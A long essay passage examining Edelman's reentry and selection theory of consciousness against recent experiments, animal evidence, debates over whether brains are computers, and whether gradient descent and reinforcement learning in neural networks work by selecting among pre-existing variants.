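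Sarasso, Casali and colleagues reviewed 182 studies that used this or related measures in *Consciousness and complexity* (2021). Complexity was high in waking, in REM sleep, when most vivid dreams occur, and under ketamine, an anesthetic that leaves people unresponsive but often dreaming. It was low in non-REM sleep, under other anesthetics and in seizures that abolish consciousness. Every study that compared conscious with unconscious states found this difference. The results fit a proposal Tononi, Sporns and Edelman made in the 1990s, that consciousness needs a brain whose parts are both specialized and well connected. This is probably the most successful prediction from Edelman's group, but it concerns complexity, which a brain might achieve without reentry.

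The slow waves themselves are a less reliable sign. Sarasso and colleagues mention large slow waves in conscious people who had taken atropine or the epilepsy drug tiagabine, and in some conscious children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder. Scalp electrodes average the activity of millions of neurons, so that activity may be more varied than the waves suggest. Edelman and Gally's argument needs evidence that brain areas have lost their independence, which large slow waves alone don't provide.

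Ketamine also complicates the claim that experience needs reentry. In 2013 UnCheol Lee and colleagues found that propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine all reduced the influence of frontal areas on parietal ones. If people dream under ketamine, experience can continue when this feedback is weak, though it could still depend on loops farther back in the cortex or through the thalamus.

### A test built for two other theories

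An ambitious recent experiment tested two rivals of Edelman's theory, the global neuronal workspace and integrated information theory. According to the latter, which Tononi developed after working with Edelman, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a whole and is located mainly toward the back of the cortex. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance, and neutral researchers, the Cogitate Consortium, collected and analyzed the data.

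Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) report results from 256 people in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Of these, 120 lay in an MRI scanner, 102 sat under magnetic sensors, and 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for two particular targets in each block. To separate seeing from doing the task, the main analyses of timing and synchrony used pictures from categories that participants did not have to watch for.

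Integrated information theory predicted that areas specialized for faces or objects would stay synchronized with the earliest visual areas, V1 and V2, for as long as the picture was visible. Instead, the synchrony ended within about 0.75 seconds and was limited to slow rhythms, and most of it was a response to the picture appearing. A different measure, which compared the strength of the signals instead of their timing, showed faster activity rising and falling together, but again only briefly. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture disappeared, but none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pattern.

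The missing synchrony is also a problem for Edelman. Reentry, as he defines it, is ongoing signaling, and people presumably kept seeing the face for the full 1.5 seconds. His group had also used fast rhythms to explain binding. But the experiment can't show whether reentry continued, because the measures of synchrony don't give the direction of signals, and areas can exchange signals without keeping a shared rhythm. Only 12 of the patients' electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. Edelman's dynamic core could also form between other areas, including the thalamus. Although the experiment found no sustained synchrony, 25 of the 657 electrodes toward the back of the brain did stay active for as long as the picture lasted.

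Everyone in the study clearly saw the pictures, so it also had no comparison between seeing and not seeing. A theory could fail this test if it predicted activity that did not appear, but the activity that was recorded could reflect visual processing unrelated to awareness.

The 2026 follow-ups so far are mostly plans, data and commentary. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe a test of the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where single neurons are much easier to record. *An open multi-center MEG-EEG dataset for studying conscious visual perception* makes part of the Cogitate data public, so supporters of reentry could search it for two-way influence. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the results reveal more about the limits of the measurements than about the theories,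 which seems right for reentry.

Another planned experiment could help distinguish Edelman's theory from Tononi's. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a test of integrated information theory's prediction that differences in connections distort the experience of space even where neurons are inactive. Edelman links experience to reentrant activity, so on his theory inactive connections should contribute nothing. The difficulty will be showing that these connections do not affect activity elsewhere.

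### Flies, bees and octopuses

If experience needs reentry, animals without reentry have no experience. Edelman and Gally wrote in 2013 that reentry had "rarely, if ever, been characterized in an invertebrate nervous system" and suggested that it may have evolved fairly recently. Their statement about invertebrates describes what researchers had found at a time when they had hardly any complete wiring diagrams to search.

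In 2023 Michael Winding and colleagues published a wiring diagram of a fruit fly larva's brain, with 3,016 neurons and about 548,000 synapses. The brain contained many loops, and the most heavily looped circuits involved the neurons leading into and out of the larva's learning center. A map of an adult fly's brain, with nearly 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024. A wiring diagram shows only that signals could return, but recordings from the fly's internal compass, which tracks the direction it is facing, support a model in which two populations of neurons excite each other in a loop.

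The fly's compass comes close to meeting Edelman and Gally's definition of reentry, except that they specified neurons that use glutamate. Insects mostly use acetylcholine for excitation, and glutamate often inhibits their neurons. Taken literally, the definition excludes insects because of their chemistry, which seems a poor reason to deny them experience. Edelman's theory also requires a loop between perception and value-category memory, and the compass is far from being one. Flies probably have reentry in the basic sense, but it is unknown whether they have such a loop.

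Bumblebees can recognize by touch a shape they have only seen, which resembles the link between the sight and feel of a cup that Edelman attributed to reentry between maps. In 2020 Cwyn Solvi and colleagues trained bumblebees to choose between cubes and balls that they could see but not touch. The bees then picked the right shape by touch in the dark, and bees trained by touch could pick it by sight. This result doesn't show that the bees experience a ball, because Darwin III also combined vision with information from its moving arm, and few people would call it conscious.

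Octopuses are a harder case for Edelman. Robyn Crook reported in 2021 that octopuses avoided a chamber where they had been kept after an acid injection, and came to prefer one where a local anesthetic had relieved its effects. This suggests that they feel pain rather than merely pull away from harm. Yet Jerath, Crawford and Barnes (2015), in *A unified 3D default space consciousness model combining neurological and physiological processes*, note that nobody had observed mammal-like reentrant connections in octopuses and their relatives. In 2023 Flavie Bidel and colleagues mapped part of the octopus's vertical lobe, which is important for memory, and found that its connections were mainly feedforward.

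An octopus might have experiences without reentry, have reentry that nobody has found, or behave as it does without feeling anything. The second possibility deserves the most attention for now, since an octopus has about 500 million neurons and researchers have mapped only a tiny fraction of their connections. If a full map showed no suitable loops, Edelman's supporters would have to abandon either the claim that octopuses have experiences or the claim that experience needs reentry.

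Jerath and colleagues also cite children born without a cerebral cortex who still seem aware of their surroundings. These cases are stronger evidence against theories that require a cortex than against reentry, because signals also run both ways between structures deeper in the brain. Some of the children have remnants of cortex, and none can describe what they experience.

### How to test whether selection is needed

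None of these experiments tests whether experience needs selection. Development and learning had already shaped the brains of the people and animals studied, and the experimenters changed only what those brains were doing at the time.

Some people see a flash the first time a magnetic pulse hits their visual cortex, so a pattern of activity can probably produce an experience even if it has never been useful before. This evidence is limited, though, because the pulse acts on circuits that already have years of visual experience.

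A stronger test could use patients who already have electrodes in their visual cortex for medical reasons. Researchers would stimulate some combinations of sites hundreds of times, rewarding patients for using the resulting flashes to make a choice, and leave other combinations unused. They would then adjust the currents until both sets of combinations produced equally strong activity and equally strong two-way signals between areas. If patients saw the unused combinations just as clearly on the first attempt, experience would not require prior selection of those particular patterns. If they saw only the practiced ones, past selection would seem to contribute something that present activity does not. Neither result would show whether experience depends on selection during early development, because an experiment on adults can't undo that selection.

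Researchers would need a different experiment to test whether circuits must compete at the moment of experience. They would show an animal one clear picture and weaken the inhibition through which rival groups of neurons suppress each other, while leaving the signals between areas intact. If the animal went on reporting the picture as usual, competition would look unnecessary. If its reports failed, the researchers would first have to rule out a seizure, which weakened inhibition can cause.

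## Whether brains are computers and whether a conscious machine could be programmed

Edelman denied that the brain is a computer, yet he tested his theory on computers and expected people to build a conscious machine one day. Whether these positions conflict depends on what "computer" means. In a narrow sense, a computer runs a fixed program on coded symbols. The standard example is the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It reads symbols from a tape one at a time, and a finite table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves along the tape and what state it enters next. In a broad sense, a computer is any system whose behavior a Turing machine could calculate.

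### Edelman's four premises

In his 1993 review and in the postscript to *Bright Air, Brilliant Fire* (1992), Edelman argued from four premises:

1. The brain's wiring is not precise. Genes do not specify the finest connections point by point, and most connections have no detectable effect at any given moment.
2. Neurons do not send each other messages in a fixed code. Learning depends on which groups of neurons tend to be active together.
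3. The world is not like a computer tape. Its objects and events have no labels until an animal categorizes them.
4. No program stands behind behavior. Clancey (1993), in *The Biology of Consciousness*, quotes Edelman's statement that "there is no such thing as software involved in the operations of brains."

Edelman concluded that the brain is not a computer. This follows much better in the narrow sense than in the broad one.

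| Premise | Against a fixed program acting on coded symbols | Against any system whose behavior a computer could calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise wiring | Some force, though programs can run on unreliable parts | None; a simulation can start with random wiring |
| No fixed code | Some force, though certain neural activity has a stable meaning | None; the numbers in a simulation can stand for voltages |
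| Unlabeled world | Strong, if the program needs ready-made categories | None; a camera also supplies unlabeled numbers |
| No program | Strong | None; astronomers can calculate orbits, and planets contain no program |

The premise about codes is too strong. Brain scans of people who lost an arm, for example, suggest that some patterns of activity stay linked to the same movement for months or longer. Edelman could reply that the researchers were reading these patterns as a code, but that the brain may not use them as one.

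In the postscript, Edelman added that sensory signals vary continuously, whereas a Turing machine has a finite set of symbols. This is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because neurons are noisy. If a voltage varies over 100 millivolts and noise hides any difference smaller than 0.1 millivolts, there are about 1,000 distinguishable levels, and ten binary digits are enough to record one of them.

Small errors could still grow, just as a single extra spike altered the activity of the whole cortex in Izhikevich and Edelman's simulation. A simulation therefore couldn't predict what a particular woman will think a minute from now. But her own brain might also do something different if its noise changed slightly, so the simulation could still behave as a brain like hers would.

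Critics disagreed about whether anyone held the narrow view. Dennett (1992), in *Review of Varela et al. & Edelman*, wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever described the mind as a Turing machine whose tape is a world of predefined categories. Clancey thought Edelman treated a whole field as one theory, but recalled that many AI researchers of the 1970s did model thinking as operations on stored descriptions. Edelman was therefore criticizing a view that researchers had held, though it was somewhat out of date by 1992.

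The broad sense of "computer" has its own weakness, because it also covers storms. Edelman could have accepted that the brain is a computer in this sense without changing his theory.

### What it means to program only the anatomy

Edelman's own models pose an obvious difficulty, since Darwin III existed only inside a supercomputer. He replied that his team had programmed its anatomy and not its behavior. Fehlinger quotes an interview in which Edelman told the journalist John Horgan that a later device, Darwin IV, was not a computer if "computer" means something driven by algorithms, or step-by-step procedures. Edelman said that if a random fault scrambled a line of its code, the device would correct itself "like a wounded organism". Horgan observed that all neural networks can do this.

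Dennett objected that Edelman's simulations were still algorithms. Edelman seems to have thought that using random numbers made them something else, but a program generated those numbers too. If the team had restarted Darwin III, one of the simulations, with the same settings and the same sequence of random numbers, it would have repeated every movement.

Edelman and Dennett were describing different levels of the same system. The program specified how to update each simulated cell and synapse, and it contained no instruction to turn the eye left when an object appeared on the left. But the program, the starting numbers and the input together determined that the eye would turn left. Edelman was right that nobody had planned the behavior and written it down, but wrong if he meant that no program produced it.

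The difference between building and programming is also a matter of degree. Fehlinger asks when a built-in value becomes so specific that the designer is really programming a category. A device built with the value "seeing is better than not seeing" still has a lot to learn, but one built with "gripping striped blocks is good" would have very little left to learn.

Fehlinger also quotes a conjecture from Edelman and Tononi's book that there are only two fundamental kinds of system, Turing machines and selectional systems. The blog Conscious Entities (2014) pointed out a tension in this conjecture. A universal Turing machine can simulate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. So although the two kinds of system are organized differently, a Turing machine can run a selectional system as a program that produces varied circuits, tests them and strengthens the successful ones,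 as Edelman's models did.

In a more modest version of Edelman's point, Clancey suggested that some abilities may be practically impossible on some hardware. This seems right, but it is a claim about speed, size and design, so better computers could make it obsolete.

### Simulating a process and having it

In the passage that the University at Buffalo reproduces, Edelman was talking about explanations when he remarked that a theory of a hurricane is not a hurricane, although the remark sounds like an objection to computer simulations of consciousness.

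The philosopher John Searle observed in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. A reader of Conscious Entities added that a Turing machine wouldn't work very well as a bread maker. On this view, a computer could calculate everything a brain does without feeling anything.

Functionalists hold that mental states depend on how a system is organized and what it does, whatever it is made of. They can reply that simulating some processes also carries them out. A computer simulating a pocket calculator that multiplies 7 by 8 gets 56, and a simulated chess player can win a real game. But examples can't settle whether experience is more like arithmetic or more like rain, which a computer can simulate without making anything wet.

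Edelman's account makes it hard for him to agree with Searle. He wrote that qualia are discriminations, and the robot Darwin VII really did tell striped blocks from others, even though a computer simulated its neurons. Dennett called Edelman's definition of qualia a functionalist one "that no true believer in qualia would tolerate". Clancey thought Edelman was as much a functionalist as Dennett, because Edelman wanted machines to imitate biological structures closely but did not insist that they be made of organic molecules.

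Edelman argued in 1993 against ignoring the brain's chemistry, writing that functionalists who concentrate on software can't explain why brains evolved so many neurotransmitters. He proposed that different combinations of transmitters allow the same anatomical network to support many different circuits, which gives selection more variants to act on. But this explains the transmitters by their function, which an artifact might perform by other means.

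Reentry could support an argument that programming an ordinary computer would not make it conscious. Edelman and Gally define reentry as two populations of neurons stimulating each other at the same time. An ordinary computer simulating this calculates the cells' activity in small batches and stores the results, so nothing inside it physically corresponds to two populations exchanging signals. Functionalists can answer that the calculated activity of each population still depends on that of the other, and that this dependence is what matters. Engineers could avoid the dispute by building chips whose artificial neurons physically signal to each other in both directions.

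### The ten steps of 2006

In the spring of 2006, Krichmar returned from a conference in Bristol and told his colleagues at Edelman's institute about the state of AI and machine consciousness. Later that day, at the weekly "Build A Brain" meeting, Edelman said, "I think the time has come to build a conscious artifact." Without notes, he then listed ten steps:

1. A reentrant architecture.
2. A thalamocortical system.
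3. Value systems.
4. A body, or "phenotype", with flexible materials and a sense of its own position.
5. Motor control, including a counterpart of the basal ganglia to choose actions and put them in order.
6. Learning and memory that generalize to new tasks.
7. Communication, at first between devices, so that one could report its state to another.
8. Thought, which Krichmar guesses meant imagination and mental simulation.
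9. Language connected to the body and a sense of self.
10. "Kindergarten", a course of training with a teacher or caretaker.

Edelman added that any sensors would do, as long as they included touch. Krichmar published the list fifteen years later from a page of notes and warned that his memory of the meeting might be wrong.

Krichmar recalls that Edelman had previously thought a conscious machine either impossible or not worth building. But in passages that Fehlinger quotes from the 1992 book, Edelman already saw no reason in principle why people could not build conscious artifacts someday, though he thought the moral issues were difficult and other tasks more urgent. By 2006, he had probably changed his mind only about whether to start building one.

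Selection is not one of Edelman's ten steps, which is surprising because he developed neural Darwinism. It may be part of the reentrant architecture, since Krichmar describes experience as selecting the associations between connected groups. In kindergarten, the machine also learns from its own history. Krichmar says that there would be too many abilities to program in at the start, and that consciousness is tied to an individual's experience. Like Edelman's earlier writings, Krichmar's notes don't settle whether a machine would need a past of its own or only the organization that such a past produces.

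Edelman, Gally and Baars (2011) publicly made a similar proposal in *Biology of Consciousness*, writing that there was enough evidence to consider designing and building a conscious artifact. They also argued that Edelman's dynamic core and Baars's global workspace are closely related. Baars had taken his idea partly from AI programs in which specialized processes share information, so by then Edelman was at least willing to work with a theory that drew partly on computer science.

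Edelman's group began work on a conscious artifact and made progress on learning sequences and forming mental images. According to Krichmar, nobody had combined all the steps toward such an artifact in one system by 2021.

### Which doubts AI has overtaken

Most of the doubts Edelman and his supporters had about machines' abilities are out of date. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, writing about Edelman's theory in The New York Review of Books in 1993, thought computers could not recognize all the different kinds of chair, because they needed unambiguous definitions. In late 2026, AI models recognize chairs they have never seen, without a programmer's definition of a chair. Edelman and Tononi thought that pattern recognition and metaphor depend on selection, not logic. AI models now do well at both on ordinary digital hardware, although this leaves open whether their training involves selection.

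Edelman told Horgan that a hunting dog's instincts are more effective than "any bunch of Harvard boys writing a program for swamps". His criticism of hand-written rules has held up well, but it does not apply to everything a computer can run. AI improved so much largely because engineers stopped writing rules for every situation and trained networks on examples instead.

In 2021 Krichmar still thought that AI systems were poor at applying what they had learned to new tasks. That is no longer true in general, since the same model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about a photograph. His other doubt, about learning over a lifetime, is better supported today, because most large models keep the same connection strengths while people use them and rely on stored text to carry information from one task to the next.

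Language is harder to judge. Krichmar says Edelman wanted a machine to do much more than pass a Turing test by seeming human in a written conversation. The machine's reports had to be accurate and closely connected to a body and a self. Current language models produce fluent text about feelings, but they learned to do this from human writing, so their statements about their own feelings are weak evidence that they have any.

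### Whether consciousness requires life

Anil Seth, who worked with Edelman on the robot Darwin VIII, argues for a stronger biological requirement in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He doubts that computation is enough for consciousness. Engineers can move a program from one computer to another, but a brain's activity continually changes the cells that produce it, so its software and hardware can't be clearly separated. Seth thinks experience depends on how a brain regulates a living body, down to the chemistry that keeps its cells alive. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

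*How to Build Conscious Machines* (Bennett, 2025) also emphasizes that software depends on the hardware that interprets it. Its title suggests that this dependence need not rule out artificial consciousness, since engineers can design the hardware too.

Others think the right kind of computation would be enough. *Will We Ever Have Conscious Machines?* (2020) quotes the view of Dehaene and colleagues that "consciousness arises from specific types of information-processing computations". They expect a machine that performed these computations to behave as though it were conscious, which is a weaker claim than that it would be conscious. Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective*, describe a "Conscious Turing Machine" based on the global workspace, in which processors compete to have their information broadcast. This design is computational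 but also includes competition among variants, so computation and selection may be compatible.

A functionalist can answer Seth that a simulation could include the changes in the cells too. Seth can correctly reply that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, but he still has to show that being alive matters for experience. Every creature that people confidently regard as conscious is alive, but they are also all made of carbon-based cells and have evolved ancestors, so we can't tell from this pattern alone which of these features consciousness needs.

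Edelman's ten steps require a body that can touch, move and sense its position, but they don't require the body to keep itself alive. A battery-powered robot that completed all ten would therefore be a good candidate for consciousness in Edelman's view and a doubtful one in Seth's.

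## Whether gradient-trained networks select among repertoires

Most AI models have no body to look after, but their training may resemble the process Edelman thought builds a brain. The models start as large random networks and end up with circuits that work. Gradient descent seems more like instruction than selection, but researchers have found something like competition inside networks during training, and the outcome often depends on the random initial weights.

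### How gradient descent works

An artificial network multiplies its input signals by numbers called weights, which roughly correspond to synapse strengths, and passes the results through several layers. During training, a program compares the network's output with the desired output and calculates a single number, the error. The gradient lists, for each weight, how quickly the error would rise if that weight increased. The program moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new examples.

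Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.5. Given an input of 2, it outputs 1, but the correct output is 3, so the squared error is 4. Raising the weight lowers the error at an initial rate of 8 per unit. With a step size of 0.05, the training program adds 0.4 to the weight. The output is now 1.8 and the squared error is 1.44. In a network with billions of weights, backpropagation finds the rate for every weight by working backward from the output.

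This is much more specific than the value signal in Edelman's robots, which was the same for every synapse it reached.

### Four tests

Edelman's theory suggests four tests for a training method:

1. Variants exist before the experience that tests them.
2. Experience amplifies some variants more than others.
3. The variants are degenerate.
4. Selection continues throughout life, guided by the system's own values.

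Any selective process needs variants that exist beforehand and some way of favoring the successful ones. Edelman's account of the brain adds degeneracy and lifelong selection, but a training method could be selective without either.

### Random weights as a repertoire

Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that gradient descent is already a kind of selection. A large network has many more weights than its task seems to require, and Erden treats their random starting values as a pool of variation. Gradient descent strengthens the patterns that reduce the error and weakens the others until the network settles.

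Erden also points out that, unlike evolution, training has no separate supply of new variants. Once training has used up the initial variation, further training changes weights that already do something useful. Erden thinks this is why networks lose old skills when they learn new ones.

This description would fit almost any training that starts from random numbers. The case for selection would be stronger if what a component becomes depended on its initial strength, as a species' growth depends on its current population. Gradient descent does work this way in a simple network.

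### Two paths to one output

Suppose that a signal can reach an output by two paths, A and B. Each path consists of two connections in a row, both of strength u, so the strength of the whole path is w = u². Path A has an effect of 1 on the output for each unit of strength, and B has an effect of 0.8. The target is 1, so the remaining shortfall is

r = 1 − w_A − 0.8w_B

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Applied to half the squared error, it changes each u at the rate 2 × u × r × effect. Since w is u squared, w changes at 2u times that rate, which gives

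dw_A/dt = 4r w_A

dw_B/dt = 3.2r w_B

Each path therefore grows in proportion to its current strength, and A grows faster because it has more effect on the output. Growth stops when r reaches zero. The result depends heavily on the start:

| Starting strength of A | Starting strength of B | Final strength of A | Final strength of B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 70% |
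| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 94% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 9% |

When both paths start at 0.01, A grows about 75-fold and B about 32-fold. When both start at one millionth, A grows about 950,000-fold and B about 60,000-fold, because the longer climb gives A's faster growth more time to widen the gap. In the last row, B starts a hundred times stronger than A and ends up contributing most of the output, although it is the less effective path. A path that started at exactly zero would stay at zero.

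The effect depends on the squaring, because if gradient flow acted on w directly, the two paths would end near 0.61 and 0.49 from either of the equal starts. Real networks multiply weights together in a similar way because they have many layers. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, show a related effect in a larger family of networks. The size of the starting weights controls a shift between a "kernel" regime, in which the network only learns how to combine features fixed at the start, and a "rich" regime, in which training can favor a few features or form new ones.

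### The replicator equation

Evolutionary theorists use the replicator equation to describe how the makeup of a population changes:

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of type i in the population, fᵢ is its fitness, and f̄ is the average fitness. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average, and it grows faster if the type is already common.

In the example, the shares of the two paths follow this equation exactly. The fitness of A is 4r and that of B is 3.2r. The main difference from a simple model of evolution is that both fitnesses fall to zero as the network approaches its target. If they were constant, B would eventually disappear, but in the network the competition ends when the target is reached, and B keeps whatever share it still has.

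Amid and Warmuth (2020), in *Reparameterizing Mirror Descent as Gradient Descent*, prove that gradient flow on squared parameters is the same as a known learning rule that updates weights by multiplication. When the weights must add up to one, that rule has the form of the replicator equation. Their proof applies to infinitely small steps, and they leave open how closely ordinary training, which takes larger steps, follows this rule.

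Conversely, *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) explains that the replicator equation is itself a form of gradient descent in some cases, given a suitable measure of distance between populations. In *Spike-timing-dependent Hebbian learning as noisy gradient descent* (2025), a learning rule based on spike timing leads to an equation that is both a gradient flow and a replicator equation. If there are two competitors and one starts with a 60 percent share, its share reaches about 96 percent after five units of time. A brain could therefore follow a gradient and select among variants in the same process.

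Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives natural selection, gradient descent and most other learning methods from the Price equation. The equation is too general for the derivation to show that gradient descent is selection in Edelman's sense. In Frank's version of natural selection, a population can move only in directions in which its members already vary, whereas plain gradient descent can change a weight in any direction that lowers the error.

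### Lottery tickets

The best-known evidence that networks contain useful variants from the start comes from Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis in 2019. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained the reduced network again. Repeating this produced subnetworks, often less than a fifth of the original size, that learned about as well as the whole network. Frankle and Carbin called these subnetworks winning tickets. The winning tickets did worse when given new random weights, so the original values mattered.

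Later work both weakened and strengthened the idea. In larger networks, Frankle and colleagues often had to reset the weights to their values from shortly after training began, because the original values no longer produced a winning subnetwork. In those cases, the useful variant seems to have formed during early training. But in 2020 Ramanujan and colleagues kept a large network's random weights fixed and searched only for which connections to keep. One resulting subnetwork recognized objects in photographs about as well as a smaller network trained in the usual way. In the same year, Malach and colleagues proved that for any target network of limited size, a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that closely approximates it.

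Ramanujan's result is close to pure selection, since the program only kept or dropped existing connections. But the program used gradients to decide which ones to keep, so using a gradient doesn't by itself make a process instructive. The result shows what selection can do, but it doesn't show that ordinary training works by selection. A trained network may contain a winning ticket and still have reached its solution mainly by changing weights.

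### Competition during training

Researchers have watched competition most closely in networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 23 numbers, 15 plus 10 is 2. Trained networks often solve this by placing the numbers around circles, so that addition becomes rotation. The numbers can go around a circle in different orders, each corresponding to a different frequency, and with 23 numbers there are 11 frequencies.

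In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that all the possible circles are faintly present in the random starting weights, but only three to five usually survive. They trained 10 sets of starting weights for the numbers 50 times each, varying the rest of the network and the training data. Circles that were stronger at the start survived more often (correlation 0.85). When they changed a circle's starting strength by hand, it survived nearly every time if made much stronger and rarely if made much weaker.

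This is good evidence that training amplifies what is already there. But survival also depended on how quickly a circle grew in the first few steps, and the surviving circles worked together as well as competing. A network couldn't do the task with one circle and needed three to bring its error close to zero. A linear equation described the circles well, with some pairs helping each other. It was simpler than the equations Ding and colleagues had expected, which were like those for predators and prey, in which species affect each other through the product of their numbers.

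He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found competition on a smaller scale. Each of the 512 neurons in their network started with a mixture of all 11 frequencies and ended with one, though together the neurons still covered all 11. They proved, for a simplified version of the network, that a frequency is likely to win within a neuron if it starts strong and its phases in the incoming and outgoing weights already roughly match. The neurons' individual signals were noisy, but the noise canceled out when the network added them.

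If this is selection, the variants are frequencies within a neuron, which is a much smaller unit than Edelman's neuronal group. Neurons that share a frequency form a kind of group, but they don't need strong connections with one another, and in this network they have none.

### The case for calling it instruction

Supervised learning fits Edelman's broad sense of instruction well. A person labels a photograph "cup", and the training program uses the label and the gradient to calculate a separate correction for every weight. The network therefore doesn't have to produce a good variant by chance. In Edelman's theory, a neuronal group that responds to the wrong thing gets no such correction, so improvement depends on another group happening to respond better.

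Self-supervised learning weakens this argument slightly because it needs no human labels. But the error still measures how far the output is from a target that comes from outside the network, and each weight still gets its own correction.

Training also seems to create features that were absent at the start. Networks trained on photographs develop units that respond to curves, fur or dogs' heads, and nobody finds detectors this well formed in random weights. A defender of selection could say that faint versions must have existed before training. Malach's proof makes this possible in principle. But if every possible detector is faintly present in a large enough network, the claim that variants existed before training becomes very hard to refute.

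In one experiment, Ding and colleagues set two circles to high strengths and reduced all the others to one millionth, but the network sometimes revived one of the weakened circles. This could be construction, but it could equally be extreme amplification, since path A in the example above also grew from one millionth to 0.95.

The main difficulty for the analogy is probably that training may not combine a rich starting repertoire with decisive competition. In the two-path example, competition is most decisive when the starting strengths are tiny, which leaves the least to select from. In the kernel regime, the features are substantial and fixed from the start, so training clearly works with existing variants, but it may blend many of them without producing a winner.

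### Different solutions to the same task

Networks that differ only in their random starts can perform equally well in different ways. In modular addition, different circles survive in different networks. McCoy and colleagues found a more practical example with BERT, an early language model. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another, varying only the random starting weights of the final layer and the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. But scores ranged from 0 to 66 percent on pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

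The copies were therefore degenerate only when compared with one another, like the circuits of different lobsters. Some evidence suggests that a single network can also contain alternatives. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain components copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled them, other components that normally did little of this copying took over much of it. This is a fairly clear case of degeneracy inside a trained network, but it doesn't show that the components competed for this role during training.

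### Reinforcement learning on language models

Selection is easier to recognize in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which many developers use after training a language model to predict text. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The pretrained model's possible answers work as a repertoire from which training selects.

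A common version compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, scoring 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. The average is 0.25, so training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight attempts fail, each score equals the average and the rewards produce no change. The replicator equation similarly compares each type's fitness with the population average.

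Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only favors existing ones. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when given dozens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version.

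Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 easy-level problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses explain little of its success. The result suggests that reinforcement learning amplified solutions the model could already produce and made some rare ones harder to find. Training on solutions from a stronger model, which Edelman would have called instruction, did extend what the model could solve.

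Two studies at least partly support the view that training selects among existing repertoires. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens lines of reasoning that were dominant early in training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changes which answers a model gives but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

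*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by making simple steps more reliable. The arithmetic makes this plausible. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a 20-step solution about once in a million attempts. At 90 percent per step, it will succeed about 12 percent of the time. Training that only amplifies the steps can therefore let the model find a complete solution that it would almost never have produced before.

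*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 features, or internal patterns of response, that training seemed to build from scratch. But the examples it describes respond to phrases such as "we can write" or to the standard wording of a final answer. The original models could presumably write those phrases too, so these features may reflect a new style of working more than a new ability.

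Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. In each of three rounds, they first trained models on a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 problems near the limit of their ability, and then used reinforcement learning. The five original models left a total of 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts each. The trained models solved 226 of these but still left a total of 350 unsolved, so they must have failed on 38 problems that the originals had solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning hardly changed the average success rate at 256 attempts. In this study, the teacher's solutions probably supplied new variants, and reinforcement learning then selected among them.

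In the most informative experiment, the researcher knew what the models had learned. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, taught small language models two operations on five-digit numbers. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. The models did each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test problem that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each of 150 problems. Reinforcement learning then had no effect on two of the three models. After one of these two had seen 100 worked examples of combined operations, it solved 6 percent of the problems on the first attempt, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 percent.

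The third model improved from 0 to 48 percent without any worked examples. Qu checked the records and found that this model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, which was apparently enough to start from.

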